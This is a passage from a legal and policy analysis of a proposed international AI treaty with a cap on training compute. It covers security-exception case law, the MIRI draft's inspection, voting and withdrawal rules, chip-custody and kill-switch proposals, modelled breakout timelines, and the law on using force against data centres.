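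States that want no review at all can say so in the treaty. In a footnote to their 2006 trade agreement, the United States and Peru provided that if either invokes the security exception in arbitration, the tribunal must find that the exception applies.

### From "necessary" to "considers necessary"

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels, and it later added a complaint about an American trade embargo. A 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice noted that this treaty, unlike the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary. The Court therefore judged necessity for itself and found that neither the mining nor the embargo was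 necessary. The United States had already withdrawn from the case. It also ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

The 1986 convention at issue in the International Court of Justice's *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008) did use the word "considers". France could refuse a request for legal assistance if it considered that the request was likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. In 2004 Djibouti asked France for its investigation file on the death of a French judge in Djibouti, and France refused because the file contained intelligence material. The Court accepted that the clause gave France very wide discretion, but held that France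 still had to use it in good faith and for a reason the clause allowed, and found that France had done so.

France lost on a smaller point, because another article required it to give reasons for a refusal and it had not given Djibouti any. In a passage quoted by the International Law Observer, the Court explained that giving reasons lets the refusing state substantiate its good faith and may show the other state how to change its request. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy. France had nothing further to do, because its reasons had become public during the case.

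### The American argument and the WTO's answer

Article XXI(b) of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations. The first two concern nuclear materials and military supplies, and the third is "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2016 Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia replied that it alone could judge every element of the exception. The WTO panel in *Russia* (2019) was the first to interpret the article.

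The United States took part as a third party and sided with Russia on this point. It first wrote that the panel had no authority to review Russia's claim. It later accepted that the panel formally had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers its essential security interests to be. It had its own interest in the answer because, four months after its first letter, it imposed steel tariffs that it would defend on the same ground.

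The panel rejected both governments' arguments. It reasoned that listing the three situations would have been pointless if the invoking state could decide for itself whether one of them existed. An outsider can establish whether there is a war and whether a government acted during it. On Russia's reading, a state's trade obligations would depend only on its own will. The panel also rejected the idea that political disputes fall outside the law, citing the International Court of Justice's view that a court must answer a legal question whatever its political background.

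The panel found further support in the negotiations of 1947. The American delegate had warned that an exception for anything a member called a security interest "would permit anything under the sun". When Australia asked whether members could still bring disputes about the exception, he answered that no article was exempt. But he also said that members could not claim that an action under the exception violated the agreement and could only seek redress for its effects. The United States could fairly cite that remark for its own position, so the history is less one-sided than the panel suggested.

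### How light good-faith review can be

The WTO panel judged for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state, and excluded ordinary political and economic quarrels. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation between Russia and Ukraine involved armed conflict, so Russia met this condition.

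The panel let Russia largely decide what its essential interests were, and let it alone decide whether the measures were needed, as long as it acted in good faith. A state must describe its interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and in more detail the less the emergency resembles armed conflict. Its measures must also be related closely enough to the emergency to make it plausible that the state took them to protect those interests.

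Russia barely described its interests. It posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest and lost border control in a neighbouring country, then cited a paragraph in one of Ukraine's trade reports. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" and found for Russia. A case note, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, describes the outcome as unusual for a WTO dispute. Ukraine did not appeal, and WTO members adopted the panel's report three weeks later.

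The test does not require security to be the main motive. Ukraine argued that Russia was really responding to Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The timing gave this argument some support, because Ukraine and the EU began applying the agreement on 1 January 2016, the day Russia introduced some of the restrictions. Under such a test, a government suffering a real cyberattack could cite the attack to justify a training run it had wanted for years, provided the run had some plausible defensive use.

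Even light review can catch a measure that has nothing to do with the emergency. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in 2017 and then failed to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that rebroadcast a Qatari company's sports channels. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has the same security exception. In 2020 a panel accepted that there was an emergency and excused measures that kept the company from hiring Saudi lawyers, since they plausibly served the aim of ending contact with Qatar. It did not excuse the failure to prosecute the pirates, because it saw no link to Saudi security. Saudi Arabia appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked new appointments to it. The two countries later reconciled, and Qatar ended the dispute in 2022.

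A panel can also find that there was no emergency. In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 the panels again rejected the argument that the exception was entirely self-judging. They held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its gravity for international relations, and that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium did not meet that standard. The United States said the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs, and in January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which still could not hear cases.

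None of these rulings forced a determined government to change course. Under an AI treaty, however, a ruling could settle whether a state that carried out a run above the cap had a valid excuse, and therefore whether the other parties may suspend their own duties or must keep to the cap. Without a ruling, each government would decide this for itself, probably in favour of what it already wanted to do.

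### What the MIRI draft provides

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no separate procedure for emergency claims, so a state that had exceeded the cap would have to defend itself under Article XI, which lets any party raise a concern about another's conduct. The accused must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar response. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection of the suspected site.

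The council can share information, hold closed technical sessions and ask the technical body for documents. If it finds a violation, it may order extra monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force. The article gives the council no deadline.

Scher and colleagues call the timetable aggressive and hope it is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting alone. It is fast by diplomatic standards, but a data centre can exceed the computation cap much sooner. At the nominal speed used earlier, one with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 13 times the capped amount in 36 hours and about 43 times in five days. A government acting in bad faith could therefore finish a large run before it had to give any explanation.

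### Whether the accused can block a finding

Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions" require consensus, and the council does not act without it. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding that leads to sanctions or the loss of hardware almost certainly counts. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. If a finding did not count as "proactive", the draft would have no voting rule for it.

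An accused council member could also prevent the others from gathering evidence, because Article X also requires consensus for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves an inspection, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, but the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. A state without a council seat cannot block a decision itself. The two powers could together find it in violation, or one of them could protect it as an ally.

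The practical case for this rule is that neither power would readily join a treaty under which others could condemn it. Scher and colleagues argue that having fewer decision-makers also makes the agreement more flexible. The draft lets each power run its own verification effort and requires the technical body to give both everything it learns. The United States could therefore conclude, without waiting for the council, that China had cheated. But the other parties would then have conflicting accounts from the two powers and no common finding, as they would without a treaty.

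The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under Article IX of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the 41-seat Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, which they may do only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state votes. An accused state therefore needs the votes of 31 other states to keep inspectors out, whereas under the MIRI draft an accused state with a council seat can block the inspection with its own vote.

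Under this rule, a council of two could not stop an inspection. If the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, neither country could vote. That might be acceptable, because the draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one party's territory, which would limit harassment. The arrangement would still be largely untested. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a request in return.

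The same default would work poorly for emergency claims, because it could turn an accusation into a finding when nobody was eligible to vote against it. A claimant should not vote on its own claim, but if only the claimant steps aside, its rival decides alone. A council led by two rivals therefore needs someone else to judge. The parties could agree on a list of experts in advance and draw a panel from it for each claim, leaving out nationals of the states involved.

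The American record suggests that great powers may refuse to accept such a panel's verdicts. They might accept a panel that only establishes facts, such as whether an attack disabled the hospitals, how large the training run was, and whether a suspected data centre exists. The WTO panels' experience supports this division of labour, because their rulings were most defensible when they decided whether a listed event had happened. Each government would still decide how to respond, but would find it harder to base its response on an invented event.

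### Proof and secret evidence

Whoever judges the claim, the party claiming an emergency should normally have to prove it, as it would under general law. If an AI treaty reversed the burden of proof, as one of the Argentine awards did in part, the other parties would have to prove that a threat they had never seen did not exist.

The sliding scale from the Russian case would be useful here. If a country's hospitals have visibly stopped working, its government should need to say little to establish the attack, though it would still have to explain why it needed a training run. A government claiming that a rival is hiding a data centre needs to give much more detail, because no UN resolution or public report is likely to confirm the claim.

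There should be an exception for evidence that the other side controls. If a government identifies a particular building and gives credible reasons for suspicion, and the state that controls the site refuses to let inspectors in, the panel should be free to draw conclusions from the refusal. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in a 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. It allowed Britain to rely more freely on inference because Albania controlled the place where the direct evidence would have been.

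Secret evidence is harder to deal with. Article XXI(a) of the GATT lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests, and Russia relied on this when it declined to explain further. Ukraine objected that Russia was using the provision to avoid its burden of proof. The WTO panel could rule with very little information from Russia because the conflict was public knowledge. If an AI treaty copied the provision, a government with no evidence of an emergency could claim that its evidence was too sensitive to disclose.

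The MIRI draft has the opposite weakness. It promises to protect state secrets, but also forbids the technical body to withhold anything from the United States or China. If an American spy in a Chinese laboratory reported an illegal training run, the United States could not give the report to the technical body without China getting it too. The United States would probably keep the report to itself, and if it later claimed an emergency, it would appear to have no evidence.

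This problem would be smaller if a few vetted experts read the evidence and did not pass it on to any government. Intelligence agencies might still refuse to share it, and the other parties would have to trust conclusions they could not check. It would often be better to use the secret evidence only to decide where to inspect. The claimant would name a site without revealing its source, and the inspectors would report what they found there.

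Nuclear inspectors have worked this way. According to Scher and colleagues, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite images and documents about Iran, and intelligence also led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later, so the method can hasten a crisis. But the demand also produced a specific refusal, which gave other governments stronger evidence than a spy's unsupported word. The method is better at detecting hidden buildings than hidden research, because inspectors may find nothing to photograph if the secret is a new training algorithm.

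### Relief before or after review

The trade cases show that ordinary litigation would be too slow. From complaint to report, Qatar's case took about 20 months, Ukraine's nearly 31 and China's complaint about steel 56. The International Court of Justice took almost 29 months to decide Djibouti's claim. Courts can issue interim orders faster. In March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine filed its case, the same court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, though Russia did not obey. Even 18 days would be too long in a dispute over a training run that takes hours.

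Patients in the failing hospitals could die while waiting for review, but if relief is granted before review, the model will exist whatever the reviewers decide. The risk of granting relief first grows with the size of the training run, and is much smaller at three times the cap than at a thousand times.

The treaty could therefore let a small emergency run begin at once in a declared data centre with inspectors present, but require approval before a larger run. The reviewers could keep more control over a small run by holding the finished model until they had done an initial review of the claim. That would delay its use by perhaps a day, which is hard on the hospitals but much better than five days of correspondence followed by a council with no deadline.

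The MIRI draft offers a possible model for such provisional relief. When inaction would pose a security risk, the director-general of the technical body can change the computation thresholds immediately, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Scher and colleagues presumably meant this power for tightening limits, but a treaty could use the same mechanism to authorise one emergency run for a short period. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so a rival could block relief unless the treaty suspended the veto for the provisional period.

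Drafters must also say what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. If relief continued, a claimant could gain by answering slowly and overloading the panel with documents, while if it ended, the claimant's rival would have the same incentive to delay. Ending it seems safer for a cap on training, provided the panel can decide without the cooperation of either side. The claimant would lose its permission to train or use the model, but could apply again if the attack continued.

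## Setting the notice period and the duties of a leaving state

Provisional relief suits a government that needs to exceed the cap for a few days. A government that wants to leave for good must usually give notice, and the length of the notice period affects how risk is divided between that government and the states that stay. If a country outside the treaty is about to overtake the members, a longer period keeps a threatened member under the cap while the outsider advances. But the others benefit from a longer period if the member is leaving in order to race, because they have more time to find out what it is doing, bargain with it and prepare. Drafters must choose the period without knowing which kind of departure they will face.

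### Four months or twelve

Finke bases the recommended four-month notice period on how long data centres take to build. If a member gives notice when an outsider starts building a data centre for a training run at the treaty's limit, the member should be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The fastest planned build for a site of that class, about a gigawatt, takes 12 months, but one developer has finished a frontier facility in about four, and Finke uses the shorter time.

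A four-month notice period would not be unusual in a treaty. It falls at the 28th percentile in Koremenos and Nau's comparison of 86 agreements, though the comparison cannot show that four months is right for AI. Finke also warns that the figure could change. If members could reliably monitor chip purchases by outsiders, they would have early warning of the threat and could accept a longer period. If data centres became quicker to build, even four months could be too long.

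The calculation also depends on a high cap. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If 16 H100s take two years to reach that limit, about 100 would reach it in four months, and an outsider could fit them in an existing server room. Construction times are therefore a poor guide to how soon an outsider could exceed a strict cap, though they are a better guide to when it could train a model beyond today's frontier, which is the real threat to the members.

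Scher and colleagues worry more about a member that leaves to race, because others might then follow. They conclude that their agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal". Article XV of their draft requires twelve months' notice, as the Outer Space Treaty does, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

Scher and colleagues chose a notice period of one year because the leaving state has duties to complete in that time. It must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move all covered chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into custody that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

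Who keeps the chips is a bigger difference between the two proposals than the eight-month gap in their notice periods. Under Finke's proposal, a departing member keeps its data centres and can use them to stay ahead of the outsider. Under the MIRI draft, the member would leave without them, so withdrawal would not help it against the outsider even if the notice period were a single day.

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader doubted that a superpower would permanently sign away power and thought the withdrawal terms needed more work. The drafting team replied that it had no particular expertise in this area and little confidence in the specific terms, and that it expected hard negotiation over them. It also argued that few members would want to leave, because governments alarmed enough to sign would deny chips to non-members. That is a reasonable prediction for countries that import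 their chips, but a country that can make its own has less to fear from an embargo, and its departure would matter most.

### How much warning the other states get

The remaining states need enough warning to respond before the leaving state catches up with them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time before it catches up changes during a pause. In the model, two countries stop developing more capable AI when the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. Copying supplies about four-fifths of its progress at first, but less remains to copy as the gap narrows.

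The follower therefore needs longer than six months to catch a leader that has stopped. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, where u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the multiplier is 2, and a six-month lead takes 12 months to erase.

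Catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that they keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months, and that research speed at a given level of capability grows with the square root of computing power. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. A secret programme that would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause would take 8.61 months if it began after one year, and 5.74 months if it began after two.

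Gan then asks how long both governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter such a programme. In the example, a government values a working agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a breakout that its rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. If the monitors catch the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and an open race follows. A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than the agreement is worth.

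If the monitors would make an average of m findings a month, their chance of catching a breakout within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 per cent when mw is about 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same chance. Monitoring lowers each government's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the amount by which it prefers the agreement to a race. The loss reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 27 × 0.383 / 1.5, or about 6.89 months. In the model this happens at month 18.9, after which the governments would no longer choose to cooperate on these terms.

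In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, while doubling it stops the agreement from starting. The countries could also commit to equal safety research and verify it, which the simulation suggests would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5 and would last until month 25.5. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme after an alarm, cooperation would end sooner, in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

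Negotiators should not rely directly on these dates. Gan presents the whole calibration as illustrative and says that no evidence supports the numbers used for how much the governments value survival and control. Small changes in the set-up also change the results greatly. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, so at the original monitoring cost the two would never reach an agreement. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks of catastrophe with the much higher ones in the underlying scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

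In this model, deterring a breakout also falls far short of preventing one, since a government that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would place a burden of about 5.2 on each government by the same formula, more than three times what either would bear.

The trend is more reliable than the dates. As long as chips accumulate, a pause leaves less and less time to respond, and comparing the two countries' models will not reveal the change. A limit on chip production, which the MIRI draft would let its council impose, would slow or stop this decline.

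Suppose the follower announces at month 24 that it is leaving. If inspectors verify that it keeps to the pause until its notice expires, the leader's warning is the notice period plus the catch-up time. That is 9.74 months with Finke's notice period and 17.74 with MIRI's. Both totals are too high if the follower keeps adding chips during the notice period, because it then catches up faster. In that case, Gan's equation for the follower's progress gives a catch-up time of about 4.9 months if its programme starts at month 28, when Finke's notice period ends, and about 3.5 months if it starts at month 36, when MIRI's ends.

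| What the leaving state does | Warning with 4 months' notice | Warning with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Complies until it leaves; catch-up time stays at 5.74 months | 9.74 months | 17.74 months |
| Complies until it leaves, but keeps adding chips | About 8.9 months | About 15.5 months |
| Starts secretly on the day it gives notice | 5.74 months | 5.74 months |

A notice period gives the leader no extra time if the follower secretly starts its programme on the day it announces its departure. With twelve months' notice, the follower would catch up more than six months before it was legally free to begin. The leader would have less than 5.74 months to act, because it would first have to discover the programme.

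This arithmetic uses Gan's illustrative figures, and the game they come from may not fit this question. Countries in the game either pause or advance in secret, and none can announce a lawful exit. The calculation also assumes that the weaker country leaves. If the leader left, the others would need time to limit the damage rather than to protect a lead.

The same figures show why a threatened member wants a short notice period. If a country outside the treaty starts racing at month 24 from six months behind, it catches the paused leader after 5.74 months. A leader that gave four months' notice on the day the outsider started would be free of the cap 1.74 months before the outsider caught up. With twelve months' notice, it would remain under the cap for more than six months after the outsider overtook it.

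A year's notice seems better for permanent exit, provided the treaty offers faster relief from a real threat, such as a joint increase in the cap or a supervised emergency run. Without such relief, a government facing that outsider would probably ignore a twelve-month rule and have a good argument for doing so.

Verification during the notice period matters more than a few extra months of notice. A government that has announced its departure has already suffered much of the diplomatic damage, so it has less to lose by cheating. Once a state gives notice, inspections should therefore become more frequent and the state should stop adding chips. The treaty should also bar a leaving party from suspending its duties during the notice period. The United States suspended its duties when it left the INF Treaty, and under a compute cap the same step would let a state begin a banned training run immediately.

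The remaining parties must also be able to act on the warning. Suppose one state gives twelve months' notice in January 2030, and a second waits to see whether the first really intends to race. If the second gives its own notice in January 2031, it stays bound by the cap until January 2032, a year after its rival was released. A treaty could let the other parties file a conditional notice that takes effect on the same day as the first state's notice, but lapses if that state changes its mind or gives up its chips. Several states might then be preparing to leave at once, which is dangerous, but each would have a reason to stay if the first state stayed.

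### Duties that continue after exit

Because accrued obligations survive withdrawal, a state that secretly exceeds the cap in March and lawfully leaves in December still has to answer for the violation. The United Nations Security Council likewise affirmed in Resolution 1887 (2009) that a state remains responsible for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed before its withdrawal.

Once a state has left an AI treaty, it is difficult to find a body to hear claims against it and a remedy worth ordering. The state will probably deny that the treaty's council has any authority over it. Drafters can prevent that argument by stating that the dispute and inspection procedures still apply to anything that happened before exit. They should also name the remedy, such as deletion of the illegal model or joint control over it, although no inspector could be certain that the state had kept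 no copy.

In the same resolution, the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to write a right of return into their export terms. A supplier could then demand back the material and equipment it had sold if the buyer left its safeguards agreement with the international inspectors, or if the inspectors' governing board found that the buyer had broken the agreement. This arrangement is clever because the duty comes from the sale and does not depend on the buyer staying in any treaty.

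Chip exporters could likewise write contracts that require a buyer whose government leaves the AI agreement to return its chips or let the seller disable them. But a government determined to race would keep its chips and accept the lawsuit. Such terms also wouldn't affect a country that builds its own chips. They would work best against small importers, which are the least likely to win a race.

A survival clause keeps part of a treaty in force for a state that has left. Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after a state's withdrawal. By late 2022, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Poland, Slovenia, Spain and the Netherlands had announced plans to leave, amid complaints that the treaty protected fossil fuels and that attempts to reform it were too weak. But the survival clause meant that leaving might achieve almost nothing in the period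 that mattered most for the climate.

The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, published that November, discouraged using a fundamental change of circumstances to avoid the sunset clause. It cited the Court's refusal in the Danube case to treat new environmental knowledge as completely unforeseen.

Raza Ali, an international lawyer, answered them in IISD's *VCLT’s Article 62*. Ali conceded that the negotiators knew about climate change by 1994, but argued that they could not have known how investors would use the treaty against climate policy. All but four of the 1,190 investment cases then on record worldwide came after the treaty was signed. Two energy companies had used the treaty to claim more than €2 billion from the Netherlands over its plan to phase out fossil fuels. Ali added that the threat of such claims could stop a government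 from passing a law, and said this had happened to a French plan to end oil and gas extraction by 2040.

Ali also interpreted the Danube judgment more narrowly. Ali accepted that provisions for absorbing new knowledge, like those in the Danube treaty, normally rule out a claim under Article 62, but argued that this bar should disappear if the parties negotiate for a reasonable time and fail to agree. If a tribunal accepted this argument in a dispute over a cap on AI training, a party whose rival had repeatedly vetoed new thresholds could no longer be told to use the treaty's revision procedure.

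The rest of the argument is less convincing. The states had promised to compensate investors whom they treated unlawfully. They now face larger and more frequent claims, but the duty itself has not been transformed in the way *Fisheries Jurisdiction* requires. Ali's suggestion that protecting fossil fuels now imperils the existence of the states concerned faces the same objection. The survival clause is also strong evidence against any claim of surprise, because its purpose is to bind states that have come to regret the treaty.

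Even a successful claim of changed circumstances might not end the 20 years of investment protection under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty releases its parties from further performance "unless the treaty otherwise provides". An investor could argue that Article 47 provides otherwise. The state would reply that the change of circumstances had undermined the survival clause too. Drafters of an AI agreement could settle this by stating whether each duty that survives an ordinary withdrawal also survives a successful claim under Article 62.

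Keeping a training cap in force for twenty years after a state withdraws, as the Energy Charter does with its investment protections, would make little sense. If efficiency tripled each year, a training run at the cap would do 243 times as much after five years. A state that had to observe the cap for decades after leaving would also gain nothing by withdrawing. The Energy Charter's clause has force because private investors can bring claims and collect money, but a surviving cap would have no comparable claimants.

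Narrower duties are more likely to last. A treaty could reasonably require a former party to keep secret whatever its officials learned while inspecting other countries' data centres, to leave any model trained under an emergency exception in joint custody, and to admit inspectors to its declared sites for a year or two. None of these duties would stop the state from defending itself against an outsider, so it would lack the most respectable reason for breaking them.

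### Would a state give up its chips to leave?

Under the custody rule in the MIRI draft, a state that withdraws leaves without its chips, so it cannot use its freedom to race and the others have no reason to follow it out. But the rule conflicts with the ground for withdrawal in the same article, because a state whose supreme interests are in jeopardy must hand over the chips it might need to protect those interests.

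The loss would extend well beyond frontier research. The agreement lets members keep using existing AI models, and many of these would run on the same covered clusters. By the time a state left, its hospitals, banks and government offices might depend on services running on those clusters. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre would be worth roughly $3.1 billion, and replacing the services would probably cost more than replacing the chips.

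A small country might still accept the bargain when it signs. If it could get advanced chips only by joining, giving them up on exit would return it to the position of a country that never joined. The drafting team seems to have had this kind of member in mind. A great power with its own chip industry would see the rule as a threat to assets it already had. It might sign only if it believed that it would never want to leave, or that nobody could make it comply.

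As in the tariff model, a government would break the agreement if leaving it lawfully were too onerous. A government that wanted to race could keep its chips by cheating or by leaving without notice. Scher and colleagues concede the general problem when they point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The governments most likely to follow the custody rule would be those leaving for reasons unrelated to AI capability, such as the cost or intrusiveness of inspections.

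Supervision would also be awkward, because the draft assigns it to the technical body and the members of the Executive Council. Chinese officials could therefore oversee the removal of American chips. The council would have to approve the place of custody by consensus, and a departing member would apparently keep its vote until the year ended. That member could reject every proposed site, but it would then have to disable the chips. In the If Anyone Builds It version, *Article XV* assigns supervision to the treaty's own agency, which a departing great power might find easier to tolerate.

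Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that do not depend on the leaving state's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install switches in the other country's clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. Manufacturers could instead build locks into new chips, which would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. The parties could also put their main data centres in third countries, as Plan A proposes.

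The licence lock looks the most promising of these because it is reversible. If a party left by mistake or returned after a crisis, the others could renew its licences, whereas a permanent switch would destroy the chips even in a false alarm. But a lock would cover only new chips, so older ones would keep working without a licence until they wore out or became obsolete. Any such device would also let a hostile government cut off a rival that had complied fully. States would have to accept that danger when they joined, and many would refuse.

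A staged version of the custody rule could be useful even if determined governments ignored it. Suppose a leaving state has to place a tenth of its covered chips in sealed storage within 30 days of giving notice, and more each month after that. A state with an honest reason to leave could meet the first deadline without giving up much. If a state refused, the others would know within a month that it probably intended to race, and they would still have eleven months of the notice period left. Refusal would be a less clear signal if the state was leaving because of a country outside the agreement, since it would then have a good reason to keep its chips.

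Sealed storage also seems better than destruction. The state could get the chips back if it stayed in the agreement, or if inspectors confirmed that an outsider had become a serious threat. It could keep enough computing power to run essential services, with inspectors present to check that nobody used it for training. A great power might accept these terms because it would be risking a delay rather than the permanent loss of its computing industry. The other parties would get less security than the MIRI draft offers, since a government with sealed chips on its territory can break the seals.

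## Limiting the use of force in the name of necessity

A state that has left an AI treaty could break the seals on its stored chips and start a banned training run. Its rivals might then consider bombing the data centre, and would probably call the strike necessary. Using necessity to justify force is the second way a government can abuse a claim of emergency. An air strike is harder to undo than a wrongful breach of a training cap, where the state can at least stop and hand over the model. The state that was bombed may also strike back.

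### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) explains that the two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the state to report its measures to the Council immediately.

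Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. Some read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and say that it must. Others would let a state act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. A UN panel took this second view in 2004, but wanted states that feared a more distant threat to take their case to the Security Council. Leopold von Carlowitz, who was counsel for Iran in a case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, quotes the panel as opposing any "rewriting or reinterpretation" of Article 51.

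The general plea of necessity does not add a third exception, because it cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression. In the International Law Commission's view, the rules on force already take necessity into account. A state that fails the test for self-defence should therefore not be able to plead necessity under Article 25 instead, even if it argues that its raid on a server hall was too small to count as aggression.

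### The *Caroline*

The best-known test for using force before an attack comes from Britain's 1837 raid on the *Caroline*, a private American steamboat. That December, rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and the *Caroline* carried men and supplies to them from New York State. A British force seized and destroyed the boat on the night of 29 December, according to the title page of the *Correspondence between Viscount Palmerston & Mr. Stevenson*, which Britain printed for its cabinet. The raiders crossed to the American shore, and at least one American died.

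New York authorities later arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for his alleged part in the raid. *The case of Alexander McLeod* gives the charges as murder and arson. Britain demanded his release, arguing that the raid was a public act, which only the two governments could discuss. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force had to stay within the limits of that need. Webster asked why the British could not have protested first, waited for daylight, or detained the boat.

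Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test in 1842 but insisted that the raid had met it. Webster let the matter rest, so the two governments agreed on the test but not on how it applied to the raid. The Commission considers the incident a case of necessity from a time when the law on force was quite different, but lawyers now use Webster's words mainly to limit self-defence. Under Webster's test, a state that attacked a data centre would have to explain why it could not have demanded an inspection, cut off the power, or waited until the staff had gone home.

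### Who judges the need for force

During the Iran-Iraq War, missiles and mines hit many neutral ships in the Persian Gulf. In October 1987 a missile struck the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and three days later the US Navy attacked an Iranian oil complex. It attacked two more in April 1988, after an American warship struck a mine. Iran sued the United States under a 1955 treaty that allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests.

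In *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice interpreted that clause in light of the general law on force, so the treaty could not excuse an attack that the Charter forbade. The United States had to prove that Iran had carried out an armed attack on it, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. It could not prove that Iran had fired the missile. The Court also held that the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective" and leaves the acting state no discretion.

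Iran still lost its claim because the attacks had not interrupted any trade that the treaty protected. *The Oil Platforms Case* argues that the Court mishandled the dispute and dealt inadequately with self-defence. This criticism is partly fair, since the Court made important findings on war in a case about freedom of commerce. But the Court's reading of the security clause is sound. An emergency clause in an AI treaty should likewise release a state only from its own duties, without giving it any right to bomb another country.

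### Distant threats: Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel argued that the reactor would give Iraq nuclear weapons to use against Israel, and that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive material. Israel did not claim that an Iraqi nuclear attack was days away. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter, but imposed no sanctions.

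In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and missile sites, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear facilities. Danon and Sa'ar (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Security Council that Iran posed an "existential and imminent threat". They said intelligence showed Iran had sped up secret work on a bomb, that diplomacy had failed, and that Israel had acted in the "last window of opportunity". They also cited the hundreds of missiles Iran had fired at Israel in 2024. Their letter does not expressly invoke self-defence or Article 51, as Just Security points out.

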